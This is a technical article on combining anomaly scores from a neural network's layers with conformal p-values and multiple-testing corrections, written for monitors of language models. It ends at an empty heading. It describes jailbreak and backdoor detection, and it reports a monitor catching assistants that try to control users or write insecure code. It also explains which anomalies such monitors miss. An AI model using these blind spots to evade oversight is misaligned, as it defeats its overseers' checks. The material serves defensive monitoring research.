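# Combining anomaly evidence across a neural network's layers and features with calibrated error guarantees

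## What is being combined, and which errors can be guaranteed?

Activation-based anomaly detection identifies inputs unlike those a neural network normally handles. A neural network is made up of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers from the previous layer and passes the result to the next. These numbers are the network's activations. The language model Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. A detector uses a statistical description of the activations recorded on ordinary inputs, and flags a new input when its activations do not fit that description. Researchers first used this method mostly on image classifiers, to catch unfamiliar pictures and adversarial ones (pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to force a wrong answer). They now also use it on language models, where the anomaly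 may be a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's safety training). Much of the literature calls the task out-of-distribution detection.

A network has many places to make such a check, and every check will sometimes flag a normal input. The statistical problem is to combine the checks into one decision, with a proven bound on how often that decision flags normal inputs.

### From activations to a score

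A detector is a rule that turns the activations at one place in the network into a single anomaly score, with higher scores meaning more unusual activations. Its input can be a whole layer or a single feature, which is one number read from the activations. A feature can be the output of one neuron, the projection of the activations onto a chosen direction, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few components from a large dictionary.

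The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let μ be the average activation vector of a layer over normal inputs and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For a new activation vector h, the distance D(h) satisfies

D(h)² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal activations vary little. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1 on normal inputs, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean. Because the neurons usually rise and fall together, (2, 2) is fairly ordinary, with a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1, while (2, −2) is very unusual, at about 8.9. Looking at either neuron alone would not reveal this, since about one normal input in twenty puts a given neuron two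 or more standard deviations from its mean.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) popularized this score for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They estimated a mean for each image class and a covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scored an image by its distance to the nearest class. They repeated this at each layer and summed the layer scores using learned weights. Work on language models often simplifies this method. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the change in activations from each layer to the next, using the variance of each coordinate but ignoring correlations. This avoids estimating about 8.4 million distinct covariance entries per layer, but it would give both points in the two-neuron example the same score of 2.83.

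The Mahalanobis distance suits activations that form a roughly Gaussian cloud, but activations may not form one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier's activations for normality, and every class failed. Their alternative makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. It rescales each activation vector to length 1, measures the distance from the new vector to every stored training vector, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

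Neither score was better on every dataset. Sun and colleagues set thresholds so that 5% of normal CIFAR-10 images raised an alarm, then counted the anomalous images that raised none. On average over five anomaly datasets, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of the anomalous images and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. The Mahalanobis distance did better on photographs of house numbers, where it missed 9% against 28% for nearest neighbours, but worse on pictures of scenes, where it missed 84% against 48%.

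The best place to look also varies. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* finds the signal of a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in training, in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wide range of features and scores on two language models that they had trained to answer some prompts with a faulty rule of thumb. No detector was effective across all models and tasks. This is a reason to run several detectors when the form of the next anomaly is unknown. Adding detectors may help less than expected, however, because tasks that were easy for one detector in the same study tended to be easy for the others.

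### Hypotheses and errors

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may contradict. Here the null hypothesis is that the input is normal, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the normal inputs used to set up the detector. The detector raises an alarm when it rejects this hypothesis. The false alarm rate is the probability that a normal input triggers an alarm, and power is the probability that an anomalous input does.

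Raw scores from different detectors are hard to compare: a distance of 60 may be routine at one layer and alarming at another. P-values put them on one scale. For a normal input, the probability that the p-value is at most t is itself at most t, for every t between 0 and 1. Raising an alarm when p ≤ 0.01 therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 1%, whatever the original units. The usual way to obtain a p-value here is to rank the new score among scores from known normal inputs, which gives a conformal p-value. A small p-value is evidence of an anomaly, but a large one is not evidence that the input is normal, as Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022).

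Suppose a monitor runs one such detector on each of 32 layers and flags an input if any of them raises an alarm. If the layers were independent, a normal input would pass all 32 checks with probability 0.99³² ≈ 0.725, so the false alarm rate would be 27.5%. But layers are not independent, since each computes its activations from those of the layer before. Depending on how they are related, the overall rate can be as low as 1%, if all the false alarms fall on the same inputs, or as high as 32%, if no two ever fall on the same input. An engineer who doesn't know the dependence can guarantee only that the rate is at most 32%. With one detector per neuron, 32 layers of 4,096 neurons would have 131,072 detectors, and at 1% each a normal input would set off about 1,300 of them on average.

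Statisticians have two standard ways of measuring errors over many tests. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. Testing each of m hypotheses at level α/m keeps the FWER at or below α. For 32 layers and a 1% target, the threshold is about 0.0003 per layer. Such a strict threshold reduces power, and *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a more lenient measure, the false discovery rate (FDR). The FDR is the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of rejections, V is the number of false rejections, and V/R counts as zero when R = 0.

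### Three questions about anomalies

Which measure an engineer needs depends on what the alarm is supposed to establish.

Most often the question is whether a given input is anomalous. All the detectors then test the same global null hypothesis, that the input is normal and so every score follows its usual distribution for normal inputs. For example, *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) computes p-values at several layers of a language model, all testing whether the input comes from the training distribution, and merges them into one. The error to bound is the false alarm rate of the final decision. Benjamini and Hochberg observed that the family-wise error rate (FWER) matters when one wrong inference is likely to spoil the overall conclusion, which is the case for a rule that flags an input if any layer's test rejects.

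An investigator with a suspicious input may instead want to know which layers or features are anomalous. Each feature then has its own null hypothesis, and for the same input some can be true and others false. If the investigator will act on every feature named, the FWER over features is the right error to bound. If the output is a list of leads for further study, bounding the FDR over features may be enough. Benjamini and Hochberg gave the example of screening chemicals for possible drugs, where some false leads are tolerable but too many would burden the confirmatory work.

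The remaining question is which inputs in a batch are anomalous. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) frames outlier detection this way, with one null hypothesis per input. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day and 10 of them are anomalous. A detector that catches all 10 and has a 1% false alarm rate will also flag about 100 normal requests, so roughly nine flags in ten are wrong even though the false alarm rate is within its guarantee. A reviewer who has to read the flagged requests will care more about the FDR over inputs than about the false alarm rate.

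These error rates coincide when every null hypothesis is true, as it is for all the layers when the input is normal. Every rejection is then false, so V = R, and the ratio V/R is 1 if there is any rejection and 0 otherwise. Its expected value, the FDR, is therefore the probability of at least one rejection, which is also the FWER. So a procedure that limits the FDR across layers to 1% also gives a false alarm rate of at most 1%, provided that the engineer flags an input only when the procedure rejects something. Magesh and colleagues build their detector on this kind of rule.

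When some null hypotheses are false, the FDR is at most the FWER and can be much lower. For example, if a procedure always correctly rejects the null hypotheses for 19 layers on an anomalous input and always wrongly rejects one more, its FDR is 5% and its FWER is 100%. An FDR bound can therefore support the claim that the input is anomalous but provide little evidence about any particular layer on the list.

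### Why false alarms have a bound and power does not

The false alarm rate depends only on how the scores behave on normal inputs, which an engineer can collect. Power depends on the anomalies, whose distribution nobody knows in advance. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no detector has decent power against every distribution of anomalies, even if its designer knows the normal distribution perfectly. A score compresses an input with many dimensions into one number, so many different inputs share the same score. Anomalies can therefore have the same distribution of scores as normal inputs and differ only in how often each input occurs among those with a given score. Such anomalies raise alarms exactly as often as normal inputs do, at every threshold.

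Adding detectors shrinks the set of anomalies that go undetected in this way, but the same construction works against 32 scores unless together they completely determine the input.

The method of combining scores also determines which anomalies go undetected. Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with two scores, T₁ and T₂, that are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 on normal inputs. An anomaly shifts the means to (1, −1), so the input looks more anomalous than usual on the first score and less anomalous than usual on the second. The sum T₁ + T₂ has mean 0 and variance 2 with or without the shift, so a test on the sum has power equal to its false alarm rate at every threshold. The alternative is to compute a p-value for each score and raise an alarm if the smaller one is at most α/2 or both are at most α. With α at 5%, this test and the sum test both have a false alarm rate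 of 5%, and their power is as follows.

| Shift in the two means | Power of the test on the sum | Power of the separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 5% | 17% |
| (3, −3) | 5% | 85% |
| (1, 1) | 41% | 32% |
| (−1, −1) | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The sum does better than separate testing when both scores rise together. Magesh and colleagues credit separate testing with a "minimum quality of performance" under every alternative, which seems too generous because the anomaly in the last row lowers both scores and hardly ever triggers either test. Changing the weights in the sum only changes which shifts cancel, since weights a and b cancel any shift in the direction (b, −a). Learned weights, like those of Lee and colleagues, move this direction away from the anomalies used to learn them.

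Guarantees on power need assumptions about where anomalies can lie. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that it is enough for a gap of some known width τ to separate normal and anomalous inputs. Assuming only that the two never overlap is not enough, because any finite sample of normal inputs is compatible with infinitely many boundaries. With the gap, their general procedure reduces to a nearest-neighbour rule that accepts an input if it lies within τ of some normal example. Whether a given network's activations leave such a gap between normal inputs and the anomalies that matter is an empirical question.

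Recent measurements on language models suggest that a monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate can still miss most failures of some kinds. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added the Mahalanobis distance of a model's activations to the output of a safety classifier, and set the threshold so that 1% of safe, familiar conversations raised an alarm. At that threshold, the monitor caught 88% of conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, 65% of jailbreaks, and under 2% of conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code.

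The same monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had machine-translated into Swahili. Statistically, these flags were correct, because the normal data contained no Swahili and the null hypothesis was therefore false. The false-alarm bound covers only inputs that resemble the normal data, so it doesn't limit how often the monitor flags other harmless inputs. When the researchers added 20 of the Swahili conversations to the normal data, the share flagged fell to 7.6%.

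## How does one detector's score become a valid p-value?

A conformal p-value ranks a new input's score among the scores of a calibration set, which holds n inputs known to be normal. If the new score is S, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as S) / (n + 1).

Suppose a detector at one layer gives nine calibration inputs the scores 31, 34, 36, 38, 41, 41, 45, 52 and 60. A new input that scores 52 ties with one of them and falls below another, so p = (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3. An input that scores 41 gets p = 0.6. An input that scores 75 is above all nine and gets p = 0.1, as would one that scores 7,500, because only the order of the scores matters.

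### Why ranking works

The proof assumes only that the n + 1 scores are exchangeable when the new input is normal, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, a normal input's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With nine calibration scores and no ties, it has a one in ten chance of being the highest.

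The full argument also covers ties. Call a score extreme if at most k of the n + 1 scores, including itself, are at least as large. The new input's p-value is at most k/(n + 1) exactly when its score is extreme. At most k scores can be extreme, because they are all at least as large as the lowest extreme score, and by definition at most k scores are that large. By exchangeability, each of the n + 1 scores has the same chance of being extreme. These chances add up to the expected number of extreme scores, which is at most k, so the new input's score has at most a k/(n + 1) chance of being extreme. The p-value is always a multiple of 1/(n + 1), so for a threshold t between two multiples, the bound for the lower one applies. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) derives the same result as a special case of the permutation test, which compares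 a statistic with its values under reorderings of the data.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new score as one of the scores at least as high as itself. Without it, a normal input would get a p-value of 0 whenever its score exceeded every calibration score, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). A valid p-value has zero probability of being 0 when the input is normal.

Ties make the p-value conservative. If a sparse autoencoder latent is zero on 98% of normal inputs, every input at zero gets p = 1, and a threshold of 0.05 flags only the 2% of normal inputs with a nonzero value. Breaking ties at random would raise that rate to 5%, but the additional flags would fall on randomly chosen zeros. Counting only calibration scores strictly above the new one is much worse, because an input at zero then gets a p-value of about 0.02 and the monitor flags nearly every input.

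The proof does not require the detector to be good. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, for the related problem of predicting sets of labels, that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. With a threshold of 0.05, a detector whose scores are random noise flags at most 5% of normal inputs, but it also flags at most 5% of anomalies.

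### Keeping calibration data out of the detector

The proof requires the detector to treat the calibration inputs and the new input alike, which a detector fitted on the calibration inputs doesn't do. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector might store the calibration inputs and score each input by its distance to the closest stored one. Each calibration input is at distance 0 from itself, so any new input scores higher than all of them. Every new normal input then gets the smallest possible p-value.

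The Mahalanobis distance fails less obviously but almost as badly in high dimensions. Suppose activations are Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates, the width of a layer in Llama-3-8B, and an engineer uses the same 10,000 inputs to estimate the mean and covariance and to calibrate. The squared distances of these inputs average about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 70. For new normal inputs, the average is about 6,940 and the standard deviation about 200, because the estimated covariance fits random variation in the first sample. Practically every new normal input would score higher than all 10,000 calibration inputs. If the engineer calibrates on a second sample instead, its scores are inflated just as much as those of new inputs, so a new normal input is equally likely to take any rank among them.

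The network is also part of the scoring rule, so calibrating on its training data is risky. The network may respond to those inputs differently than to new inputs of the same kind.

Splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for fitting the detector and for calibrating it. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes alternatives that repeatedly fit the detector on part of the data and score the inputs left out. These use the data more efficiently but lack the simple split's exact guarantee. The simple split usually seems the better choice for a deployed network, because normal inputs are often plentiful.

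Choosing a layer is also a kind of fitting. Suppose an engineer calibrates a threshold at each of 32 layers, tests them on known jailbreaks and keeps the layer that catches the most. By chance, some thresholds are too low, so they catch more jailbreaks but also raise more false alarms. The choice therefore favours layers whose false alarm rate is too high. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a target false alarm rate of 1% and independent errors across layers, the worst of the 32 layers has a false alarm rate of about 1.8% on average. The engineer won't always pick the worst layer, so the average rate after selection can't exceed this in this case.

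Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, study the same bias in prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers meant to include the right one with, say, 95% probability. Picking the model with the smallest sets on the calibration data lowers that probability. They review Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound on this drop, and the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. The same argument applies to alarm thresholds, because it only limits how much the observed distribution of scores can differ from the true one. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5% target, it guarantees a false alarm rate of at most about 10.5% when choosing among 32 layers and 13.2% when choosing among 16,384 features.

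The standard remedy is to choose the layer on one sample and calibrate on another. The guarantee is then as good as if there had been only one candidate, as *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) confirms for prediction sets. For outlier detection, *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) describes the extra split as essential after picking the most effective detector, and reports that it usually reduces power only slightly when data are plentiful.

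Liang and colleagues avoid the extra split by including the new input in the selection and treating it the same way as the calibration inputs. The n + 1 inputs remain exchangeable if the selection doesn't depend on which one is new, but the monitor has to repeat the selection for every new input. This kind of selection also doesn't always work with procedures applied later to the p-values. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives an example with three calibration inputs and two test inputs in which each p-value remains valid after selection, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure exceeds its FDR limit.

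### What the guarantee averages over

The bound proved so far is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it averages over the draw of both the calibration set and the new input. But an engineer normally draws one calibration set and uses it for every later input. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that marginal validity describes average performance across researchers with different datasets, which may not satisfy any one of them. A calibration-conditional guarantee instead bounds the false alarm rate for the particular calibration set in use, and this bound holds with a stated probability over the draw of that set.

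If the inputs are independent and their scores are continuous, we can calculate exactly how much the false alarm rate varies between calibration sets. With n = 1,000, a p-value is at most 0.05 when at most 49 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, since 50/1001 is just below 0.05 and 51/1001 is above it. The alarm therefore sounds for any input that scores above the 50th highest calibration score, and the false alarm rate is the share of all normal inputs that score above it.

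We can replace each calibration score with the share of normal inputs that score above it. For any detector, these shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The 50th highest score has the 50th smallest share, and the 50th smallest of 1,000 independent uniform numbers follows the Beta(50, 951) distribution. In general, with n calibration scores and a threshold α, the false alarm rate follows Beta(r, n + 1 − r), where r is α(n + 1) rounded down. Bates and colleagues credit this result to Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*.

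Beta(50, 951) has mean 0.050 and standard deviation 0.007. About 95% of calibration sets give a false alarm rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. The rate is above 5% for 48% of them, though usually only slightly, so an engineer who sets the threshold at 0.05 can't guarantee a rate of at most 5%. At stricter thresholds, the rate varies more relative to its mean, because few calibration scores lie in the extreme tail. At 0.01, with the same 1,000 calibration inputs, the standard deviation is nearly a third of the mean.

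In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) used real images to test how the false alarm rate varies between calibration sets. They split about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they fixed the threshold at 0.1 and measured the false alarm rate on the other images, of which there were more than 520,000. The theory predicts that these rates follow a Beta distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.003, and the curve they fitted to the 53 rates had nearly the predicted parameters.

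The Beta law needs independent inputs, whereas the marginal guarantee needs only exchangeable ones. Suppose the n + 1 inputs are a random shuffle of a fixed list. The first n inputs then determine the last one, so an alarm on it is either certain or impossible. The alarm rate is still right on average over shuffles, but for any single calibration set it is 0% or 100%, not close to 5%. In practice, the main danger is overcounting independent scores. A thousand conversations of 500 tokens each do not provide 500,000 independent calibration scores, because tokens in the same conversation resemble each other.

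Both guarantees also average over different kinds of normal input. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a nominal error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. A monitor could similarly have a low false alarm rate overall but a high one for programming questions. Vovk's solution is to rank each new input only among calibration inputs from the same category, which makes the marginal guarantee hold within every category. Each category then needs its own large enough calibration set.

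### A bound for the calibration set in hand

To be confident about one particular calibration set, the engineer can require new inputs to beat a higher-ranked score. Suppose the alarm sounds for inputs above the r-th highest calibration score. The false alarm rate exceeds α only if fewer than r calibration scores fall in the top α of the normal distribution. The number that do is binomial, with n trials and success probability α. So the rate is at most α with confidence 1 − δ if

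P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1) ≤ δ.

The engineer takes the largest r that satisfies this condition. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) uses a bisection search on the Beta distribution to find the equivalent p-value threshold for image anomaly detectors.

The strictest rule, r = 1, requires the fewest normal inputs. It flags an input only if its score exceeds every calibration score. Its false alarm rate exceeds 5% only when all n calibration scores miss the top 5% of the normal distribution, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability is 0.051 for n = 58 and 0.0485 for n = 59, so an engineer who wants a false alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence needs at least 59 normal inputs. A 1% rate requires at least 299 at the same confidence. In general, a false alarm rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ requires n to be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α).

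The next table shows which calibration score a new input must beat, at 95% confidence, and the false alarm rate that results on average.

| Calibration inputs | Score to beat for a 5% limit | Average rate | Score to beat for a 1% limit | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest | 1.7% | not possible | – |
| 299 | 9th highest | 3.0% | highest | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 5th highest | 0.5% |
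| 10,000 | 464th highest | 4.6% | 84th highest | 0.8% |

The minimum of 59 inputs is therefore enough for the guarantee but conservative, since it produces on average only a third of the permitted false alarms. With 10,000 inputs, the gap between the average and permitted false-alarm rates is small at 5% but still noticeable at 1%. The exact binomial condition is worth computing because Vovk's simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality (a general bound on averages), requires about 600 inputs instead of 59.

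This rule covers one threshold chosen in advance, but many methods for merging p-values use several thresholds and need the p-values to be reliable at all of them together. Bates and colleagues construct calibration-conditional p-values that meet this need. With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration set, these keep the false alarm rate at or below t for all thresholds t simultaneously. To construct them, Bates and colleagues find a sequence b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n uniform numbers is at most bᵢ for every i. They then replace the ordinary p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

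Many sequences qualify, and the choice matters most for small p-values. With n = 1,000 and 90% confidence, the sequence that Bates and colleagues recommend raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377. Adding the same margin to every p-value, as the standard Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would suggest, raises the smallest to about 0.04. Even the recommended sequence makes inputs harder to flag. At a 5% limit, an input must exceed the 50th highest calibration score with an ordinary conformal p-value, the 41st with a 90% guarantee at that threshold alone, and the 33rd with a 90% guarantee at every threshold. This confidence applies to only one detector at a time. To be 90% sure of all 32 layers at once, without assumptions about how they are related, the engineer needs δ = 0.1/32 for each.

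### Small p-values need large calibration sets

With n calibration inputs, a conformal p-value is never below 1/(n + 1), however strange the input. A single detector with a threshold of 0.01 therefore needs at least 99 calibration inputs. Using many detectors requires more. For example, the Bonferroni correction divides an overall false alarm rate of 1% equally among 32 layers, which gives each layer a threshold of about 0.0003. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. It stays within the permitted false alarm rate but has no power to detect anomalies. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) recommends checking for this problem before trying to improve the detector, since the check needs no examples of anomalies.

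For K detectors and an overall rate a, an alarm is possible only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ a/K, so n must be at least K/a − 1. At a 1% rate, this is 3,199 inputs for 32 layers and 1,638,399 for 16,384 sparse autoencoder features.

At these minimum sizes, an input is flagged only if its score exceeds every calibration score at some layer or feature. The highest of 3,199 scores varies widely between calibration sets, so the false alarm rate does too. At a single layer, it follows Beta(1, 3199), whose standard deviation is almost as large as its mean. An engineer needs 9,585 calibration inputs to be 95% confident that one given layer stays within its share of the 1%, and 20,674 are enough to be 95% confident that all 32 layers do.

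A monitor with such a low false alarm rate also needs a detector that separates anomalies from the most unusual normal inputs. AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal input, measures this poorly. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated detectors with the same AUROC and found that their power differed by tens of percentage points, because power depended on how many anomalies each detector caught at very low false alarm rates.

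Fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores and reading the p-value off its tail removes the limit on how small the p-value can be. The Python package that Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach describe offers this option, with the warning that it gives up the finite-sample guarantee. A p-value of 0.0001 from 1,000 calibration inputs then depends on the curve's assumed shape in a region where the engineer probably has no data.

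## Which ways of combining p-values remain valid when layers are dependent?

A monitor with K detectors computes K p-values for every input, and a merging rule combines them into one number. The rule is valid if that number is a p-value. Some rules are valid only for independent p-values, some also allow certain kinds of dependence, and some are valid under any dependence.

Layers are dependent, partly because each one builds on the one before. In a language model such as Llama-3-8B, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers share much of their activations. All K scores also come from the same input, so a normal but unusual prompt, such as a very long one, may raise the scores at many layers together. If the detectors share a calibration set, an unlucky draw of that set can distort several p-values at once.

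In *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021) recall the statistician I. J. Good's distinction between tests "in series", which use separate bodies of evidence, and tests "in parallel", which all use the same evidence. Layer scores are tests in parallel. Vovk, Wang and Wang also point out that if an analyst assumes independence anyway, the merged test checks two claims together, that the input is normal and that the p-values are independent. An alarm may then only mean that the p-values are dependent.

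### Bonferroni

For a target false alarm rate of α, the Bonferroni rule flags an input if any of its K p-values is at most α/K. Equivalently, the merged p-value is K times the smallest one. Its validity follows from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a normal input,

P(some pᵢ ≤ α/K) ≤ P(p₁ ≤ α/K) + … + P(p_K ≤ α/K) ≤ K · α/K = α.

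This argument makes no assumption about how the p-values are related. The thresholds can differ between layers as long as they add up to α, so an engineer who expects anomalies in the middle layers can give those layers larger thresholds in advance.

If the layers are independent, the rule gives a false alarm rate close to the target α. With K = 32 layers and a 1% target, the rate is 1 − (1 − 0.01/32)³² = 0.995%. If the layers are identical, all 32 raise false alarms on the same inputs, and the rate is α/K, or about 0.03%. The engineer could then have used a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.0003 and stayed within the limit. But relaxing the threshold isn't safe without knowing the dependence, because the stricter threshold already gives the full 1% rate if no two layers ever raise a false alarm on the same input.

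### Fisher's method

Bonferroni uses only the smallest p-value, so ten slightly suspicious layers count for no more than one. Fisher's method uses all the p-values by computing −2(ln p₁ + … + ln p_K), which follows a chi-square distribution with 2K degrees of freedom if the p-values are independent and uniform. It flags the input if this sum is in the top α of that distribution.

With ten p-values and a 5% target, Fisher's method raises an alarm when the sum −2 Σ ln p reaches 31.41. If the ten layers are so similar that their p-values are identical, the sum is −20 ln p, which reaches 31.41 whenever p ≤ e^(−1.57) = 0.208. A normal input has a p-value that low 20.8% of the time, so the false alarm rate is about four times the target. The rate is too high because Fisher's method counts ten copies of one mildly unusual result as ten separate pieces of evidence. At a 1% target, the false alarm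 rate is 15.3%, about fifteen times the target. The rate also rises with the number of layers. With 32 identical layers and a 5% target, it is 27%, and it approaches 37% as more layers are added.

Weak dependence can do similar damage if there are enough p-values. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's method on many inputs scored by one detector. The p-values are dependent only because they share n calibration inputs, and the correlation between any two is 1/(n + 2). If there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, and both numbers are large, a nominal 5% test has a false alarm rate of about 20.5%. Fisher's method can be corrected for dependence, but Vovk and Wang (2018), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, describe the resulting p-values as approximate.

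### Simes' test and Benjamini-Hochberg

Simes' test gives credit for agreement without adding up evidence as freely as Fisher's method. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest as p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍K₎. The merged p-value is the smallest of

K·p₍₁₎, (K/2)·p₍₂₎, (K/3)·p₍₃₎, …, p₍K₎.

Simes' test flags an input if at least one of its K layer p-values is at most α/K, or at least two are at most 2α/K, and so on, up to all K being at most α. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are at most kα/K, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. It rejects nothing if no such k exists, so flagging an input whenever Benjamini-Hochberg rejects at least one layer's hypothesis is the same as running Simes' test.

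Simes' test never gives a larger merged p-value than Bonferroni's, because it takes the smallest of several numbers, one of which is Bonferroni's K·p₍₁₎. Its false alarm rate is exactly α when the p-values are uniform and independent, and also when they are uniform and identical, since the merged p-value is then the common value. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves that among rules based on sorted p-values, only Simes' test and its multiples have the same distribution in both cases. The paper adds that good behaviour in these two extreme cases doesn't guarantee it for dependence in between.

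Two layers are enough to show how the test can fail. Let α be 5%, so that Simes' test flags an input if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. Suppose that normal inputs behave as follows:

- 2.5% have p₁ ≤ 0.025 and p₂ above 0.05
- 2.5% have p₂ ≤ 0.025 and p₁ above 0.05
- 2.5% have both p-values between 0.025 and 0.05
- the rest have both above 0.05.

Each p-value is valid on its own, since it is at most 0.025 for 2.5% of normal inputs and at most 0.05 for 5%. But the test flags 7.5% of normal inputs, because p-values of 0.025 or less never occur on the same input, while those between 0.025 and 0.05 always do.

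The excess here is a factor of 1.5, or 1 + 1/2. In general, the highest false alarm rate Simes' test can have is α times (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), so dividing α by this sum makes the test valid under any dependence. The sum is called the Benjamini-Yekutieli factor because Benjamini and Yekutieli used the same correction to control the false discovery rate. Hommel had found it earlier for the merged p-value.

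A short proof explains where the sum comes from, and Vovk, Wang and Wang use a more general form of it. For Simes' test at some level β, the proof gives each layer points based on its p-value. A layer gets 1 point if its p-value is at most β/K, 1/2 if it lies between β/K and 2β/K, 1/3 in the next band, and so on down to 1/K in the last band, which ends at β. Larger p-values get nothing. If Simes' test flags the input, then for some k, at least k layers have p-values of at most kβ/K. Each of these layers gets at least 1/k, so the total is at least 1.

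For a normal input with uniform p-values, a layer's p-value falls in each band with probability β/K, so its average score is (β/K)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). Averages add even when layers are dependent, so the average total score over K layers is β(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean m is at least 1 with probability at most m, so the false alarm rate is at most β(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

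### When the corrected rule beats Bonferroni

Magesh and colleagues use the corrected rule to combine K = 11 scores from ResNet34, an image classifier: Mahalanobis distances from five layers, a second type of score from five layers, and one score from the classifier's output. For K = 11, the correction factor is about 3.02. The thresholds at a 1% target are as follows.

| Scores that must agree | Bonferroni | Corrected Simes |
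|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00091 | 0.00030 |
| 3 | – | 0.00090 |
| 4 | – | 0.00120 |
| 11 | – | 0.00331 |

With 11 scores, the corrected rule can flag an input that Bonferroni misses only if at least four scores are extreme. If only one is extreme, the corrected rule requires a p-value three times smaller than Bonferroni does. If three are extreme, its threshold is still slightly stricter, so Bonferroni would also flag any input that meets it. The minimum number of extreme scores grows slowly with K, reaching five for 32 layers and 11 for 16,384 sparse autoencoder features.

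Magesh and colleagues also multiply the factor by 1 + ε, where ε is a positive number chosen by the user, to get a guarantee for the particular calibration set used. With ε = 1, which they call conservative, the total factor is about 6.04. Bonferroni would also need an extra margin for this guarantee, so it is fairer to compare the methods without ε.

Agreement between layers also helps when calibration data are scarce. With 1,000 calibration inputs, 32 layers and a 1% false-alarm target, Bonferroni can never raise an alarm, but the corrected Simes rule can if the input scores above every calibration score in at least 13 layers.

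### Does positive dependence make the correction unnecessary?

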